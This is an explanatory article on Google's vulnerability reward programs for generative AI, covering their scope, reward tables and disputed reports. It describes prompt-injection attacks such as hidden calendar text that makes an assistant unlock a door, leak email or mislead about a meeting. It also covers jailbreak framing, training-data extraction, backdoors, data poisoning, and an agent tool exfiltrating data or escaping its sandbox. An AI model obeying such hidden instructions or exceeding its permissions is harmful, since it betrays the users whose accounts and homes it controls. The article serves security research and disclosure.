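# Google's bug bounty for generative AI

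## What is Google's bug bounty, and why did it add generative AI?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find a security flaw in a company's products and report it privately. Google calls its bug bounties Vulnerability Reward Programs, or VRPs. It started the first ones in 2010, and in October 2023 it expanded the programs to cover flaws specific to generative AI, systems such as Google's Gemini that write text or make images on request. Google at first handled the AI reports in its Abuse VRP, a program for product features that people can misuse on a large scale. On 6 October 2025 it moved them to a separate program, the AI VRP.

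### From report to payment

Under Google's general rules, researchers testing a product may attack only their own accounts, so someone who suspects that strangers can read a user's files must show it with accounts they control. To report a flaw, the researcher fills in a form on Google's Bug Hunters website, explaining the flaw, how to reproduce it and what an attacker could gain. Google prefers a short proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the attack works) to a video about the consequences. According to Google's page about reporting security issues, the researcher then receives an automated reply with a tracking number.

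Security engineers then triage the report, deciding what kind of problem it describes, if any. They give it a priority label, which they use only to sort the queue. Google warns in its FAQ that a report marked P1, which looks urgent at first, may turn out to describe a feature working as intended and earn nothing, while one marked P4 may earn a substantial reward.

Triage takes skilled labor, and AI has made it harder. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty because of a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) says Google had complained in March of AI-written reports with invented explanations of how to trigger a bug. Other reports described real coding mistakes in code that never runs. Google plans an update in early 2027 and has meanwhile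 pointed researchers to its other bounties. These include the AI VRP, where Google directs reports of open-source flaws closely linked to its AI products, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

If a report passes triage, a reward panel decides how much to pay. Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy* describes a weekly meeting of senior employees from the product security team, who start from the most dangerous attack they can think of that uses the flaw. A researcher who underestimates a bug's severity can therefore earn more than they expected. Only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. The panel will reconsider an amount if the researcher provides new information, but Google has full discretion over whether to pay and can cancel the program at any time.

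Google's finance team, not its security team, handles payment, at least for the Chrome browser. A member of the finance team contacts the researcher to arrange it, according to *Life of a Security Issue*, a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Researchers can give the money to charity instead, and Google will usually double the donation.

Meanwhile the product's engineers work on a fix. How long they take depends on the severity of the flaw, the difficulty of the repair and the team's other work. Google expects researchers to keep the flaw private for a reasonable time, and in exchange promises to respond promptly and fix bugs "in a sensible timeframe". The security industry calls this arrangement coordinated disclosure. A researcher who publishes early, or sells the flaw through a broker, will usually lose the reward.

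### From one program to several

Google's bug bounty began in 2010 with payments for flaws found in Chrome. On 1 November of that year, Google extended it to its websites, including YouTube, with a top reward of $3,133.70 (Prince, 2010, *Google Expands Vulnerability Program to Web Applications*). Google received 43 valid reports in the first week, while most of the staff who had guessed the number expected about ten.

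Mein (2012) reported in *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research* that more than 200 people had submitted over 1,100 genuine issues, 730 of which had earned a reward. About half of the rewarded bugs were in software from companies that Google had bought, which suggests that outsiders were especially useful where Google's engineers had not written the code. The vast majority of the first reporters had never sent Google a bug before it offered money. This is decent evidence that paying attracts new people, though it comes from a manager on Google's security team, and the publicity around the launch may also have attracted some of them.

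Google later added programs for particular products and problems, including Android devices, mobile apps, Chrome extensions and its cloud services. In July 2021 it put the main reporting forms on a single site, as described in The Next Web's *Google has a new site to report bug bounties across its platforms* (2021). It launched its open-source program in August 2022. A researcher who can't tell which program a flaw belongs to can send it to the general one.

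### Loopholes and abuse risks

Most bug bounties pay people for reporting security vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what the product's designers meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files. An engineer fixes the flaw, and the rest of the product works as before.

Google uses the term "abuse risk" for a feature that can do unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google's *What is an abuse risk?* gives the example of a social app that lets people upload their contacts to see which friends have joined. If the app has no limit on lookups, a spammer can upload one batch of contacts after another and build a large database of users to target. Each lookup works as designed, so there is no loophole to close. Google says that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", and that the remedy is usually to keep the feature and add protection,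 in this case a quota.

Google formally invited reports of platform abuse in *Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse* (2018), after already paying for some such reports for two years. It assigned their review to its Trust & Safety team, which deals with spam and fraud. Google's examples included ways to bypass account recovery at scale and to buy things from Google without paying.

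An offer like this could easily bring in millions of complaints about spam, so Google had to separate a method of abuse from a single case of it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still illustrate the difference with an example about Google Maps. A researcher can earn a reward for a technique that shifts a listing's rating by flooding it with fake reviews that Google's systems fail to detect, but not for reporting one business with suspicious ratings. The example is older than Google's AI bounty, since Help Net Security's *Google offers rewards for techniques that bypass their abuse, fraud, and spam* quoted it from the 2018 rules. Google (2020) stated the same test more generally when it raised its abuse rewards. A report qualifies if it leads Google to change the product's code, but not if it only leads Google to remove a piece of content.

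### The extension of October 2023

In July 2023 Google and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in AI systems. In August the companies supported a public event at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, where thousands of people looked for problems in generative AI. In September Google described how it was carrying out the commitments, and on 26 October it announced in two posts that it was extending its bounty to AI.

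Two Google vice presidents, Richardson and Hansen (2023), explained in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* why Google added generative AI to its bug bounty. They argued that outside researchers, not the companies that make the products, discover some of the biggest vulnerabilities, and they expected rewards to draw more research toward AI. They also argued that generative AI raises concerns that traditional digital security does not, such as unfair bias, manipulation of the model and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). Google therefore needed new guidelines on what to report.

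Google (2023) published those guidelines in the other post as a table of AI attacks, marking each as in or out of scope. The table drew on a recent report by Google's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own AI systems the way a real adversary would.

It is hard to judge how much the White House pledge mattered. Google presented the extension as a way of carrying out the pledge, and Crisp and Keller (2023) repeated the point that December in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*. But Google had been running bounties for 13 years by then and was putting AI into more and more of its products, so it had its own reasons to extend the program, and the pledge may have influenced when it did so more than whether it did.

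In the announcement, Richardson and Hansen cited hallucinations as one reason for new guidelines, but the table published the same day excluded them from rewards. A researcher who read only the announcement could have wrongly expected Google to pay for reports of hallucinations.

### What the attacks look like

Several of the attacks in Google's table work because language models cannot reliably tell which text to obey and which to treat only as information. A chatbot receives all of its input as text, including its developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to read.

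In a *direct prompt injection*, a user types instructions that make the model ignore its rules in the user's own session. Suppose a developer tells a cooking website's chatbot to discuss only recipes. A user then tells it to forget its earlier instructions and write a poem about trains, and it does. The developer may be annoyed, but no other user is harmed.

In an *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the victim's AI system will read. For example, a stranger could send you a calendar invitation whose description tells any AI assistant to finish its answer with the word "pineapple". When you ask your assistant what is on today, it lists your meetings and adds "pineapple", even though you never typed that instruction and probably never saw it. The same method can do real harm once an assistant is able to act. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays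 bug hunters up to $30K* relays two of Google's examples: a hidden prompt that causes Google Home to unlock a door, and one that summarizes all of a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. For example, a model trained not to write insults might refuse to write a rude verse about the user's cat, but write one when the user asks for a play in which a pirate insults a cat. Jailbreaks and direct prompt injections overlap, and people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak overcomes the model's training, while a direct injection usually overcomes the developer's instructions.

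*Training-data extraction* means getting a model to reproduce items it learned from. If a user types the first line of a famous poem and the model continues it word for word, the user has extracted a piece of training data. Nobody minds, because the poem is public. It would be different if the model completed a private person's name with their home address. (Google's table gives "membership inference" as another name for this attack. Researchers normally use that term for something else, which is working out whether a particular record was in the training data.)

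Given these attacks, it makes sense that Google put AI reports in the Abuse VRP. An assistant that summarizes email has to read text written by strangers, so Google can't remove the risk without removing the feature. It can, however, add protections, such as asking the user to confirm before a door unlocks. One false answer from Gemini is like one fake review in the Maps example, because correcting it does little about the next one. A hidden instruction that works on anybody's inbox is more like the technique for flooding a listing, since an attacker can repeat it against many people and Google can respond by changing the product.

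### Why Google opened a separate program

From the start, some attacks on generative AI did not fit neatly into the category of abuse. Google's 2023 table also covered the theft of a confidential model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Stealing them looks much more like an ordinary security breach than the misuse of a feature. If an indirect prompt injection uses a hidden instruction to make an assistant leak a victim's email, a researcher could describe it as an abuse risk or as a security flaw that exposes private data.

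The label could affect the reward, because Google had separate reward tables for abuse and general security reports. It graded abuse reports by how likely the attack was and how much harm it would do, and general security reports by the kind of access an attacker would gain and how sensitive the affected product was.

Google acknowledged the problem when it launched the AI VRP. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes two of its security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, who called the 2023 extension a huge success but conceded that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". They also said there had been confusion about how Google handled AI-related abuse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google designed the new program around feedback from researchers who took part in the old one.

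The new program puts abuse and security rewards for AI products under a single set of rules. One panel reviews every report and pays the highest amount that either category allows, so researchers no longer lose money by choosing the wrong label. Google also defined an AI issue as a flaw in which interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part. A conventional bug in an AI product does not meet that definition.

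Complaints about what a model says, including jailbreaks, go through the feedback buttons in each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that these buttons record details, such as the model version, that Google's AI safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and retrain the model.

Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* credited the new rules with giving researchers more clarity about scope and rewards. Some confusion remained after the launch. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine both reported that prompt injections were out of scope. Direct prompt injections are out of scope, but Google's examples of the door and the stolen email summary are both indirect prompt injections, and both qualify.

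| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Google begins paying for flaws in Chrome and, from 1 November, in its websites |
| 15 August 2018 | Google formally invites reports of abuse methods |
| July 2021 | The Bug Hunters site brings the main programs together |
| August 2022 | Google opens its open-source program |
| July 2023 | Google and other AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
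| 26 October 2023 | Google extends its bounty to generative AI, under the Abuse VRP |
| 6 October 2025 | Google opens the AI VRP and moves AI reports into it |

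## Which AI flaws does Google pay for, and which does it turn away?

In October 2023 Google sorted attacks on AI products into five classes and set a condition for each that determines whether a report can earn a reward. Its Abuse VRP rules still used the same conditions in March 2025.

| Attack class | Google pays if | Google does not pay if |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | An injection that the victim cannot see changes the victim's account or assets; an injection reaches a tool whose response drives decisions that directly affect victims; or a user extracts a system prompt containing sensitive information | A user gets forbidden, misleading or false content in their own session |
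| Training-data extraction | The recovered items leak sensitive, non-public information | The items are public or harmless |
| Model manipulation | A backdoor or poisoned training data leads to a change in a victim's account or data | The model's output changes no victim's account or data |
| Adversarial perturbation | An attacker can reliably make a security control misclassify something, and can exploit the error | The error offers no realistic path to harm |
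| Model theft | The attacker obtains the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | The copy is inexact, or the model is not confidential |

### The conditions of 2023

Some prompt attacks qualify for a reward even if they don't change anyone's account. Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applications, and one applicant hides a line in a résumé that makes the model rank the other applicants lower. The line affects people who never saw it, so a flaw like this in a Google tool could earn a reward. A *system prompt*, which Google also calls a preamble, is the text a developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Google pays for extracting a system prompt only if the prompt contains something sensitive.

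In model manipulation, the attacker changes the model itself. A model with a *backdoor* behaves normally until it receives a particular input, such as an odd phrase, that triggers behavior the attacker chose. In *data poisoning*, the attacker plants material in the training data to influence the answers other people later get from the model. Google pays for either one only when a product uses the model's output to change a victim's account or data. Read literally, this rule excludes some serious attacks, such as poisoning a model so that it recommends a fraudulent investment to millions of people, because the attack would not change any of their accounts.

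An *adversarial perturbation* is an input that reliably makes a model give a very unexpected answer. Google pays for one that defeats a security control, such as a malicious file altered so that an AI scanner labels it safe. It doesn't pay for other mistakes, such as an app labeling an altered photo of a dog a muffin, unless they give an attacker a realistic way to harm somebody.

Google pays for model theft only if the copy is exact. Training an imitation on a model's answers produces a similar model with different weights, so the imitation would not qualify.

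Google may also pay for flaws outside the five classes if they clearly meet its ordinary rules for a security or abuse issue. It does not pay for issues it already knows about, or for output that appears to be under copyright, which has its own reporting channel. It also excludes cases where someone uses an AI product to do harm that other tools already make possible. Google's examples are finding a flaw in open-source software that public code-scanning tools could also find, and answering a harmful question whose answer is already online. This last exclusion makes sense for a fact that any search engine would find, but it is harder to apply when a model gathers scattered facts into usable instructions, and Google's table gives no guidance on such cases.

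### The eight categories of 2025

The AI VRP replaced the five classes with eight categories. TechRadar lists them as S1, S2 and A1 through A6, and identifies S1 as attacks that change a victim's account or data. S and A presumably stand for security and abuse. The table below matches the other labels to categories by the order in which press reports list them.

| Label | Category | What qualifies |
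|---|---|---|
| S1 | Rogue actions | Changing a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact |
| S2 | Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaking a victim's sensitive information without their approval |
| A1 | Phishing enablement | Planting lasting web code that other users see on a Google-branded site, with no "user-generated content" warning, if the result is convincing |
| A2 | Model theft | Obtaining a confidential model's complete parameters |
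| A3 | Context manipulation | Lastingly manipulating a victim's AI environment from another account |
| A4 | Access control bypass | Taking data that is not security-sensitive from a place the attacker should not be able to reach |
| A5 | Unauthorized product usage | Turning on server-side features without authorization |
| A6 | Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stopping an AI service from working for other people |

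In one example of a rogue action, from heise online's *Google*, a doctored calendar entry makes an assistant open smart shutters and switch lights on or off. Context manipulation can also start with a calendar invitation, but the attacker aims to change how the assistant works from then on. According to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, the attack must work without significant user interaction.

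Google now sorts attacks by what the attacker achieves, whereas its 2023 headings sorted them by how they work. Most of the conditions in the 2023 table already concerned results, such as a change to an account or a leak of private information, and in 2025 Google moved the results into the headings. In two of the 2025 categories, model theft and unauthorized product usage, the victim is Google itself.

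Google now classifies a prompt attack by its effect. It is a rogue action if it changes the victim's account, data exfiltration if it leaks their email, and context manipulation if it has a lasting effect on their assistant. An injection that only skews a decision, like the one in the résumé, has no obvious category. Extracting a sensitive system prompt might count as an access control bypass, but it isn't in the category descriptions.

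They do not mention training-data extraction either. S2 may not cover a model that recites a private person's address from its training data. The model has leaked sensitive information, but Google describes S2 as a leak without the user's approval, and that person may never have used the product.

Backdoors and poisoned training data probably count as rogue actions, since the condition they had to meet in 2023 was close to the current definition of S1. Model theft still has its own category, but the category appears slightly narrower. In 2023, stealing a model's exact architecture (the design of the network) was enough to qualify, while the 2025 description mentions only parameters.

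Adversarial perturbation is the hardest to categorize. None of the eight categories mentions misclassification, and Google now requires that a generative system be an integral part of any AI issue. A scanner that only labels files safe or unsafe isn't generative, so a researcher who caused it to mislabel a file might have to report the flaw through another Google program.

The program covers prompt injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account, as heise online reported. The press reports that all prompt injections are out of scope were wrong, because the program's categories depend on a flaw's effects.

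### Why Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks

Google treats jailbreaks, false statements and alignment issues as content issues. An *alignment issue* occurs when a model behaves in a way its developers did not intend, possibly with no attacker involved. SecurityWeek reported that Google told researchers a reward program is not "the right format" for content issues, because the program exists to bring in security and abuse reports and reward them quickly.

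Google has given three more specific reasons for not paying for jailbreaks. A jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Jailbreaks also have no single fix, and Google has said that fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". Finally, to improve what a model says, Google needs to find trends across many reports, and the feedback buttons in its products are better for this than a panel that judges reports one by one. Any user can send feedback with the buttons, but Google doesn't pay for it.

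The argument about trends is convincing for everyday faults. If a chatbot gets a date wrong, Google learns very little from one more example, and paying for each one would attract an endless supply of similar reports.

The lack of a complete fix is a weaker reason, because Google pays for other problems that it can't completely fix, including indirect prompt injection.

The argument about the user's own session works for a rude poem, but not for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon. The user wanted the instructions, and the people at risk are outside the session. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, calls for Google to pay for jailbreaks that reveal dangerous information. It proposes that every AI company at least reward evidence that a model gives substantial help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological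 or nuclear weapons. It argues that internal testing will miss some of these failures and that many people already look for them and share them online for fun.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has paid for jailbreaks since at least August 2024, when it offered up to $15,000 for each new *universal jailbreak*, a method that works across a wide range of harmful questions. It offered up to $25,000 in a program that ran for about a week in May 2025. By the time of the post, it offered up to $35,000 for techniques that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard against harmful output, and make the model answer a fixed set of dangerous biological questions. Researchers must apply or be invited, show relevant experience and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

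OpenAI's "safety" bounty is fairly close to Google's. It pays mainly when an AI agent causes material harm, for example by exceeding its permissions or obeying a prompt injection. It excludes cases where a model merely produces forbidden content, reasoning that traditional security fixes cannot address them. But OpenAI also ran a separate bounty for about three months that offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeated five biological safety questions on one model, GPT-5.5, in one product. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a broader program called 0DIN that pays for jailbreaks of other companies' models.

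Anthropic and OpenAI pay for a small class of jailbreaks that they can check against fixed questions, and Anthropic's engineers can use the reports to strengthen the particular safeguard being tested. As a compromise, Google could do the same without paying for every false answer. The forum post proposes going further and rewarding a jailbreak that worked only once, since a terrorist may need only one success. It calls OpenAI's requirement that safety flaws be reproducible at least half the time far too strict. But accepting one-off results would make triage much harder, because a company would have trouble telling a weakness from a fluke.

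There is little evidence yet that safety bounties find many flaws. OpenAI's program had rewarded six reports when the post appeared, and its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but few people may have known about the program, or OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepted and rejected. The post recommends that all the companies publish real examples of both, with reasons.

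### What other AI companies accept

Google's refusal to pay for jailbreaks is common in the industry. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. The University of Edinburgh researchers chose the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, then searched for their policies on the main bug bounty platforms, the web and the companies' own sites. They found no way to report a flaw at 36% of the companies. Only 48, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies.

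The researchers then counted how often those policies accepted or excluded each kind of AI flaw. Some of their results were:

| Flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization failures | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
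| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Most policies name only a few flaws, so the numbers are small, but the pattern is fairly clear. Companies nearly always accept a flaw when they define it by the security goal it violates, such as keeping one customer from seeing another's data. They are less consistent when they define it by a technique, and they mostly reject complaints about content. They most often excluded flaws because there was no demonstrable impact (eight companies) or because the model was behaving as expected (seven).

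Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with about 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. Google appeared in more of the discrimination cases than any other company.

This gap does not show that companies are refusing the wrong reports, because the database depends heavily on news coverage, and a chatbot that says something offensive makes a better story than a data leak that engineers quietly fix. The researchers recommend that companies at least track content issues through dedicated reporting channels and share data with outside researchers, but they don't ask companies to start paying for these reports. Google's feedback buttons meet only the first part of that recommendation.

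The study also misreads Google's statement that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", from which it takes its title. It treats the statement as a reason for excluding content issues, but in Google's rules the statement is part of the definition of an abuse risk, which is what the Abuse VRP pays for. Google gives other reasons for not rewarding jailbreaks.

The study's policy data end in August 2025 and its incident data in December 2024, so it describes Google's rules before the AI VRP. It already counted Google among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports.

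### Reports that Google declined

In September 2025, shortly before the AI VRP opened, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported a flaw in Gemini to Google, according to Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini*. ASCII smuggling uses characters that people cannot see but a language model can read. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the researcher's own account, by vict0ni, describes a calendar event whose visible title was "Meeting", but Gemini told the recipient that the meeting was optional. Hidden text could also make Gemini give a false organizer and a malicious link, even if the recipient had not accepted the invitation.

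Google declined to fix it. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reported Google's explanation that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person) and that a change would not make users less prone to such attacks. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* interpreted this as Google placing the responsibility on the user.

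Google had a reasonable case under the rules at the time. The victim could not see the injection, but it changed nothing in their account, and a scammer can already put a false name and a bad link in an ordinary invitation. The case is weaker under the table's condition on decisions, since people use an assistant's answer to decide which meetings to attend and which links to open. The attack might also fit the new context manipulation category, if Google considers a misleading calendar entry a lasting change to the victim's AI environment.

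Google's claim that a change would not help users is less persuasive. Users can judge a suspicious invitation if they read it themselves, but Gemini's summary gives them no sign that part of it came from hidden text. FireTail found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the attack, but DeepSeek and Grok did not. If its tests are right, a defense was practical, though FireTail sells security services and has an interest in alarming results.

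*Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which hidden text on a web page led Antigravity, a Google tool whose AI agents write and run code, to send a user's passwords and code to an attacker. Although this seems to be a clear case of sensitive data exfiltration, reports of it could not earn a reward because Google had already listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues that it was working to fix. Another researcher said that Google had marked a similar report as intended behavior, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to fix the problem.

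Google had some warning of these flaws. Antigravity is based on code that Google licensed from another coding tool, Windsurf, and Embrace The Red's researcher had reported several of the flaws described in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* to Windsurf in May 2025. Google began listing the issues publicly only after researchers started reporting them in Antigravity. A company can fairly refuse to pay for information it already has, but researchers who test a new product before such a list is published can't know which discoveries will count, and they may do a lot of work without being paid.

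Google did award a bounty for a later discovery, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*. In January 2026 the company Pillar Security reported a prompt injection that let an attacker run code even in Antigravity's strictest security setting, and Google patched it on 28 February. Google had already listed code execution through prompt injection as a known issue, but Pillar found a way around a protection that cautious users relied on.

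## How does Google decide the size of a reward?

From October 2023 to October 2025, Google used two lists to set rewards for AI reports, one for abuse risks and one for security flaws. The AI VRP replaced them with a single table of base amounts, which Google adjusts for the quality and novelty of each report.

### The abuse grid

Google set abuse rewards by combining a rating for impact with one for probability, as the March 2025 version of Google's Abuse VRP rules sets out:

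| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium probability | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low probability | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

The odd amounts are a hacker joke: 1337 and 31337 look a little like "leet" and "eleet", slang for "elite".

Impact covers the number of users at risk and the attack's potential to harm them, for example by violating their privacy or costing them money. Probability depends on what the attacker needs beforehand, such as the victim's ID or access to their device, and on how likely the victim is to notice the attack.

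The grid weights the two ratings equally, so a very harmful attack that is very hard to carry out earns the same $1,337 as an easy one that does little harm. The biggest gap is at the top, where a close call between high and medium on one rating can cut the maximum from $13,337 to $5,000. The panel can also pay more than the grid for an unusually clever technique, or less for one that needs unusual cooperation from the victim. It can treat one report as several bugs, or give several related reports a single reward.

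### The security table

AI reports that Google judged to be security flaws came under its main VRP instead. That program's standard amounts go up to $101,010, for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the servers behind Google's most sensitive products, and an exceptionally good report of such a flaw could earn $151,515. The part of its table most relevant to AI assistants covers logic flaws that get past a significant security control. In February 2025 Google offered these amounts for them:

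| What the attacker reaches | Products where a flaw could compromise a user's account or device | Products where a flaw could expose particularly sensitive data | Ordinary Google products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive personal information | $50,000 | $50,000 | $31,337 |
| Other personal or confidential information | $31,337 | $20,000 | $13,337 |
| Other data or systems | $13,337 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

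A researcher who made an assistant leak private email could earn between $13,337 and $31,337 if Google classified the problem as a security flaw, but at most $13,337 if Google classified it as abuse.

### The 2025 table

The AI VRP sorts products into three tiers, which SecurityWeek lists. *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* (McDade, 2025) names the core Workspace applications.

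| Tier | Products |
|---|---|
| Flagship | AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps, and core Workspace applications such as Gmail, Drive, Meet and Calendar |
| Standard | AI features in AI Studio (a tool for developers), Jules (a coding agent) and the other Workspace applications |
| Other | AI features elsewhere in Google's products, with some exceptions |

The press reported these base rewards:

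| Category | Base reward |
|---|---|
| Rogue actions | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
| Phishing enablement | Up to $5,000 |
| Model theft | Up to $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Up to $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Less than $5,000 |
| Unauthorized product usage | Less than $5,000 |
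| Cross-user denial of service | Less than $5,000; $100 in standard products |

The figure for context manipulation comes from *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* (Particle.news). *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (Miliani, 2025) gives $100 as the lowest reward in the program.

Google adjusts the base amount with multipliers for quality and novelty taken from its main VRP. In February 2025 the main program paid 1.5 times the base amount for an exceptional report, the full amount for a good one and half for a poor one. A good report describes the flaw accurately, demonstrates it, lists the steps to reproduce it and briefly explains its impact. An exceptional one also identifies the root cause and proposes a fix.

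Miliani quotes Google as saying that the multipliers could raise a reward to up to $30,000. This is 1.5 times $20,000, so under the February values an exceptional report would reach that maximum without a novelty bonus. But the February rules did not mention novelty, so Google may have changed the values when it added the bonus, or capped the combined total.

The panel usually starts from the most dangerous use of a flaw, but the main program's rules say that Google judges the impact a report demonstrates, not its potential impact. Perhaps the panel will consider the worst consequences of an attack that a researcher has demonstrated, but won't pay for a purely speculative one. Either way, researchers have good reason to demonstrate as much as they safely can.

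### An example: the invitation that unlocks a door

Suppose a stranger sends a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction. When the victim asks the Gemini app what is on today, the app unlocks the front door. The calculation below assumes that:

- The attacker needs only the victim's email address, and the victim doesn't have to accept the invitation.
- The victim has connected a smart lock to Gemini, which opens it without asking for confirmation.
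- The researcher demonstrated the attack on their own account and lock, and was the first to report it.
- Google did not already know about the flaw, and treats the Gemini app as the vulnerable product.
- The quality multipliers of February 2025 apply, and the report earns no novelty bonus.

On the abuse grid, the impact looks high because a burglar could enter the house, but the panel might rate it medium because the attack threatens only people with a connected lock. The probability also looks high because asking about the day's meetings is normal use, although the victim might hear the lock open. The reward would be up to $13,337 for two high ratings, $3,133.70 to $5,000 for one high and one medium, and $1,337 for two medium ratings.

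In the main security table, the attack fits best under "other data or systems". Google's examples include Google Chat among the products where a flaw could expose particularly sensitive data. If Gemini belongs there too, a good report would earn $10,000. The panel could reduce this if it thought the attack required significant interaction from the victim. In Google's example, a reduction for minor impact lowers $10,000 to $7,500, and a reduction for user interaction would presumably do the same.

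Under the AI VRP, the attack is a rogue action in a flagship product, with a base reward of $20,000.

| System | Poor report | Good report | Exceptional report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse grid, both ratings high | No set reduction | Up to $13,337 | No set increase |
| Main security table | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| AI VRP | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

A poor report might contain a video of the door opening but leave out the text of the invitation. Under the AI VRP, this would cost the researcher $10,000 if Google's engineers could still reproduce the attack. The abuse rules had no multiplier for quality, but if a vague report didn't show that the attacker needed no access to the victim's account, the panel might rate the probability medium and pay at most $5,000.

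A researcher who showed only that Gemini claimed to have unlocked the door would probably earn nothing, because a false claim is a content issue.

### What the prices imply

Google told researchers that the AI VRP's goal was "to focus researchers on the most impactful AI issues", according to Miliani. The rewards suggest that Google judges impact mainly by harm to users. The two best-paid categories involve a victim's account or private information, and a leak of sensitive data earns as much in AI Studio as in Gmail.

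Stealing a confidential model, by contrast, earns at most a quarter of the reward for a rogue action in a flagship product. Yet Google's earlier rules said that models often contain sensitive intellectual property and that "we place a high priority on protecting these assets". One likely reason for the lower reward is that the theft harms Google first, and harms users only if the thief then uses the model against them.

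The program's scope may matter more. Breaking into a server to copy the model's weights exploits a conventional flaw, which falls outside the AI VRP but could earn far more under the main VRP. The $5,000 therefore covers the narrower case of extracting the complete parameters by interacting with the model. That would be very difficult with a large model, and the parameters could be worth far more than $5,000 to a competitor. The reward is unlikely to tempt anyone willing to sell a stolen model, but it gives an honest researcher a legal way to be paid.

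Google pays much more for attacks on its browser. A *full-chain exploit* of Chrome, which combines several flaws to get from a web page to control of the victim's computer, can earn up to $250,000, more than eight times the AI VRP's maximum. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* says that Google offers another $250,000 for a way around MiraclePtr, one of Chrome's protections against memory errors.

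There are good reasons for a large gap. A full-chain exploit gives an attacker broad control of a computer, while a hijacked assistant can do only what its permissions allow. The exploit has also traditionally taken much more work because the attacker must defeat several layers of protection. A prompt injection may need only a well-worded email. Criminals and governments also buy browser exploits, so Google has to offer enough to compete with them.

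The argument about work has weakened. In October 2026, Google paid the security company XBOW $250,000 for a full-chain Chrome exploit that its researchers built in six days with an OpenAI model (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). The argument about permissions will also weaken as people let assistants handle more of their email, purchases and homes.

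The AI VRP's rewards also look modest compared with those of more similar programs. If the main program's February 2025 amounts still apply, a conventional flaw that exposes confidential information in one of Google's more sensitive products earns $20,000 or more, while an AI flaw that leaks the same information has a base reward of $15,000. Anthropic's top reward for a jailbreak is $35,000, which is higher than Google's maximum for taking over a stranger's assistant. But the AI VRP's highest base reward is about 50% above the old abuse grid's maximum, so most researchers who report serious AI abuse earn more than before.

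### How AI-written reports changed Google's other bounties

In 2026 Google changed several other programs because AI had made reports much easier to produce. It began in March with its open-source program, which pays $100 to $31,337. For certain groups of projects, Google started to require stronger proof, such as a merged patch (a fix the project has already accepted) or a demonstration in OSS-Fuzz, its service for finding crashes by feeding programs unexpected input. It also stopped paying for some less serious flaws, according to Keverenge.

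Google's new rule concerns the proof in a report, not whether AI wrote it. CSO Online (2026) reported that the program would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but the passage it quotes from Google does not support this.

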